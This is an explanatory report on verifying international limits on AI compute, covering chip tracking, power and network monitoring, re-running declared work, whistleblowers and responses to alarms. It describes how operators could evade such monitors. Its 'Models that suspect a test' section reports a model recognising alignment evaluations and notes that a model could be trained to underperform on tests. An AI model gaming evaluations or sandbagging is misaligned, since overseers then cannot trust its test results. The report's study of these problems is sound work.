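| **Method** | **What it observes** | **What it could expose** | **Time needed** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | Where chips are | Targets for an attack | Under 1 year |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | The same, less precisely | 2–4 years |
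| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a model together | Very little | Under 1 year |
| Power readings compared with recordings of approved work | Whether chips are doing anything else | Code, while inspectors make the recordings | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors beside the chips | What the chips compute | Models and code, if the processor is insecure | 2–5 years |
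| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the work took place as declared | Models, code and data | 1–5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Any secret an employee knows | Under 1 year |

### Counting and following chips

Governments could start with methods that arms inspectors already use. Each state would list its AI data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers and use cameras to make sure that no chips leave. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time.

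A count cannot reveal chips that a state never declared. Satellites can spot large buildings but may not be able to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and a determined state could build underground. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Older chips are the main gap, because companies had sold millions of them by 2024 and nobody had kept a central record.

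Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without the other state's permission. But they may be unwilling to show their evidence, which was one of the problems in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

### Checks built into chips

A chip can help show where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. It signs the answer with a secret key so that no other chip can answer for it. Built-in security features could also make a chip keep a signed record of every job it runs. Baker and colleagues think such records could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method.

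All this depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location or its records. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's products. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips could cost $120 billion.

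Some designs would also make a chip refuse unapproved work. This would prevent violations as well as detect them, but it would let somebody turn off another country's AI, which is what China's internet regulator feared about Nvidia's H20 chip. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

### Sensors and monitors outside the chips

Inspectors could instead leave the chips alone and monitor them from outside. Thousands of chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' requests by itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with only slow links between the groups. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code. The slow links would also hamper permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video, and better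 methods of training over slow links could defeat the scheme.

Power meters are another option, since every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the data and the number format, and the operator controls both. An operator can do its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much this could hide. Let h be the share of a machine's capacity that the declared work takes up, let r₁ and r₂ be the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, and let c be the lowest energy per hidden operation. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the hidden work that a perfect meter cannot rule out, as a share of capacity, is

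h(r₂ − r₁)/c,

as long as the machine has enough spare time to do it. If declared work takes up half the capacity and costs between 1 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, and hidden work costs 0.8, an operator could hide work worth a quarter of the machine's capacity.

From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a verifier relying on power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to up to 116% of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. When they let the verifier re-run the declared work and imposed several other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is still the work of 5,900 chips.

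Measuring a chip's current from moment to moment can reveal much more about its work than measuring its total energy use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded it doing approved work. Software that flagged anything different from those recordings caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, even when the training used one of five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and one of them caught only 43% of it when the operator used an unfamiliar disguise.

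Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from thousands of chips at once, as a large unapproved training run would produce.

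An operator could also sabotage the verifier's recordings of approved work by secretly training a model during the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recorded stretches that set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra false alarms that could have warned the verifier. Testing the monitor on undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because it still flagged nearly all of it.

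### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. The verifier picks a few intervals at random. For each one, it repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks whether the result is close to the later copy. This takes far less computing than the original run, but the verifier needs a secure place to do it because the material is so sensitive. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard it as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

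An operator might forge records that pass the test. Even genuine records show only that the declared work took place, not that the chips did nothing else. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that falsely claimed to have repeated that many calculations could hide a third of its computing. Verifiers would therefore need to combine re-running with sensors or network monitors.

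*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one such combination. Network taps, which are devices on the cables, copy the data going in and out of a group of chips and compute a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the data. Only the hashes leave the building. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed room. If the operator has altered the data since it was hashed, the hash will no longer match and the check will fail. Computers in the room also rerun the declared model to see whether it gives the recorded answers, and check that the work was allowed. The verifier normally learns only whether the sample passed.

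*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method but does not address undeclared chips. Its taps can monitor only the data centres where they are installed.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can report violations that no instrument would catch, including at hidden data centres. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini, so a large project could have many potential witnesses. If 100 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that inspectors will hear about it. If only ten people know, the chance is 18%. A government can make a report less likely by keeping the group small, choosing loyal people and watching them. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

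The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on such calculations. Biopreparat was huge, yet 16 years passed between its founding and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection. Most employees did not know the full extent of the programme, and those who did had good reason to be afraid. Scher and Thiergart recommend guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and holding interviews in neutral places. Interviews can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, so Baker and colleagues would limit them to agreed questions.

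### The pilots of 2026

Companies have begun to test some of this equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo argues that such tools could let the United States and China both slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

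Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial on 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The start-up is installing several kinds of checks, including a secure processor that starts before the server does and equipment that restricts network traffic. The institute's specialists will try to break these checks without showing Lucid their plans in advance, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10%.

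Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress report by Amodo, which rates the security of re-running servers, the inspection of installed taps and physical security as not on track. According to the report, attempts to break a re-running system had not begun. These admissions deserve more weight than the companies' hopeful claims, because both companies have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

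Cost figures for verification are still mostly targets. Cankaya thinks a verification system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For four million chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $1.2 billion.

### What to do about an alarm

Suppose one state thinks there is a 10% chance that another is cheating. It has a check that catches 90% of cheating but raises an alarm 10% of the time when the other state is honest. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve cheating, and the check would catch 90 of them. It would also raise 90 false alarms in the other 900. After one alarm, the chance of cheating is therefore 50%. If a second, independent check of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 90%. If the second check finds nothing, the chance falls back to 10%.

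The second check has to be independent, meaning that whatever causes one to fail is unlikely to cause the other to fail. Two power sensors that rely on the same sabotaged recordings will make the same errors, while an interview with the engineers can go wrong for different reasons. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer would cover all four ways of cheating. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, though the technical layers need much more work first.

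More layers of verification also produce more false alarms. If six independent checks each have a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest state will set off at least one of them 47% of the time. If its rival treats every alarm as proof of cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. But if the two sides get used to dismissing alarms as technical faults, a state that is cheating can use the same excuse.

Governments can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing beforehand on what follows an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps, in which the verifier first asks for an explanation, then investigates, then demands closer inspection of the suspicious site, and finally asks for a temporary shutdown there or imposes a limited penalty. In the example, asking for an explanation and checking again would be reasonable at 50%, and asking for a shutdown at 90%. Like the joint commissions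 of the Cold War, such a procedure would also let an honest state find out what had alarmed the other side.

How a government interprets an alarm depends on how much it already mistrusts the other side. A government that already thought cheating was 50% likely would be 90% sure after a single alarm, and would see the agreed second check as a delay that helped the cheater. This is a reason to agree on the steps that follow an alarm while relations are calm.

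### Whether AI falls in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect almost no treaties on technologies that the whole economy uses and whose military and civilian uses look alike. AI seems to fit both conditions, since the same chips can run a hospital's model or a targeting system. But a limit on the size of training runs would apply equally to hospitals and armies, so inspectors would have to establish how much computing took place and of what kind, not whether its purpose was peaceful. The Biological Weapons Convention cannot be verified this way, because compliance with it depends on purpose.

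*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles.

The trade-off between transparency and security may also be less severe for AI than for most technologies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal becomes easier to reach when inspections catch more cheating without making an attack more rewarding. A sealed room that reports only whether a sample passed could make such inspections possible. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) similarly argues that new tools could make rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets.

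Inspectors would still learn the locations of the data centres, which an enemy could then bomb. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. Scher and Thiergart recommend that states build AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors see only the data centres.

### Cheaper training and hidden chips

Any limit based on computing power will weaken with time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a forbidden model every year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in three years. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres, none of which would necessarily look suspicious. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites, and perhaps eventually ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification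 methods, leaves open whether chips sold to consumers could be used to break an agreement.

Baker and colleagues accept that this approach cannot keep a given level of AI out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or expensive experiments on new algorithms.

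This approach suits an agreement meant to last a few years better than a permanent one. It also makes delay a problem, because every year adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to trace.

### Who builds the monitors, and what they could steal

When there is a monitoring device in a rival's data centre, the owner fears that it is being used for spying, and the verifier fears that the owner has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, oversee its manufacture and take apart a random sample of the devices.

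Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever share a chip they both trust. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya would therefore let each side bring its own computer to the sealed room. Glass fibres would split the light carrying the data so that both computers receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if both computers produced the same one. The two sides would need to inspect only the fibres and other simple parts.

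This design looks more promising because neither side has to prove that a complicated chip contains nothing hidden. But it is still only a design, and its author published it partly to find out what is wrong with it.

The operator's greatest fear is that inspectors will steal its model. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 trillion bits. If each check reveals one bit, pass or fail, then revealing that many bits would take more than 4,000 years at ten million checks a day. A dishonest device could also leak a bit by failing on purpose, so Cankaya proposes limiting the number of faults allowed before an investigation begins.

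Some secrets, however, are much smaller than a model. An engineer could explain a valuable improvement to a training method in a paragraph, and an inspector could memorize it. No government will dismiss this risk, because the UN's inspectors in Iraq turned out to have helped American intelligence. Methods that need no access to code, such as counting chips and restricting the links between them, have an advantage here, even though they reveal less.

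### Models that suspect a test

Many proposed agreements would let a state release a powerful model only after it passed safety tests. Inspectors would first have to check that the model the state tested is the one it uses. They could compare hashes of the tested model and the model in use, or run the test inside a protected part of a chip that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. Scher and Thiergart consider this problem nearly solved in theory, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government.

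Even a genuine test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of alignment, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

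Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A pass reduces the chance to about 2%. If dangerous models often recognise the test, and it therefore catches only 30% of them, a pass reduces the chance only to about 15%. A developer could also train its model to underperform on the test.

Testers can retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its internal workings. With Cankaya's taps, the verifier would instead choose samples of the model's ordinary work after the model had done it. The model would have no special test to recognise, but the verifier would find dangerous behaviour only after it had happened. An agreement that used tests alone would be fragile. Limits on the size of training runs avoid the problem because they do not depend on how a model behaves.

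### What a regulator or the public could check

A national regulator has an easier job than a foreign inspector because it can demand access by law, and because a company has fewer means of hiding a data centre than a government does. A regulator could use sealed training records to check some of the companies' recent promises. For instance, the records could show when Anthropic began training its next model, though not when it would have begun without the six-week delay it announced.

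Companies that rent out computing power could report suspicious customers, much as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this comparison does not extend to a company that uses its own chips, because no intermediary exists to report it.

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted confidential testing, using security features in chips to run safety tests without exposing secrets. If a regulator published the results with a hash of the tested model, it could later check whether the company had released the same model.

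These powers are also open to abuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that someone could misuse verification tools, and that research on them could help people cheat. A government that can see what every large data centre is doing could use the information against a company it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this danger easy to imagine. Baker and colleagues would monitor only very large projects and limit the information to what the rules require.

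The public can make only limited checks. Journalists can compare satellite pictures and building permits with a company's account of its data centres. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat published tests, and a difference in scores might reveal that the company had tested one model and released another. Neither method works for a model that a company uses only internally. People outside the company would have to rely on a regulator or independent evaluator with access, or on an employee willing to talk.
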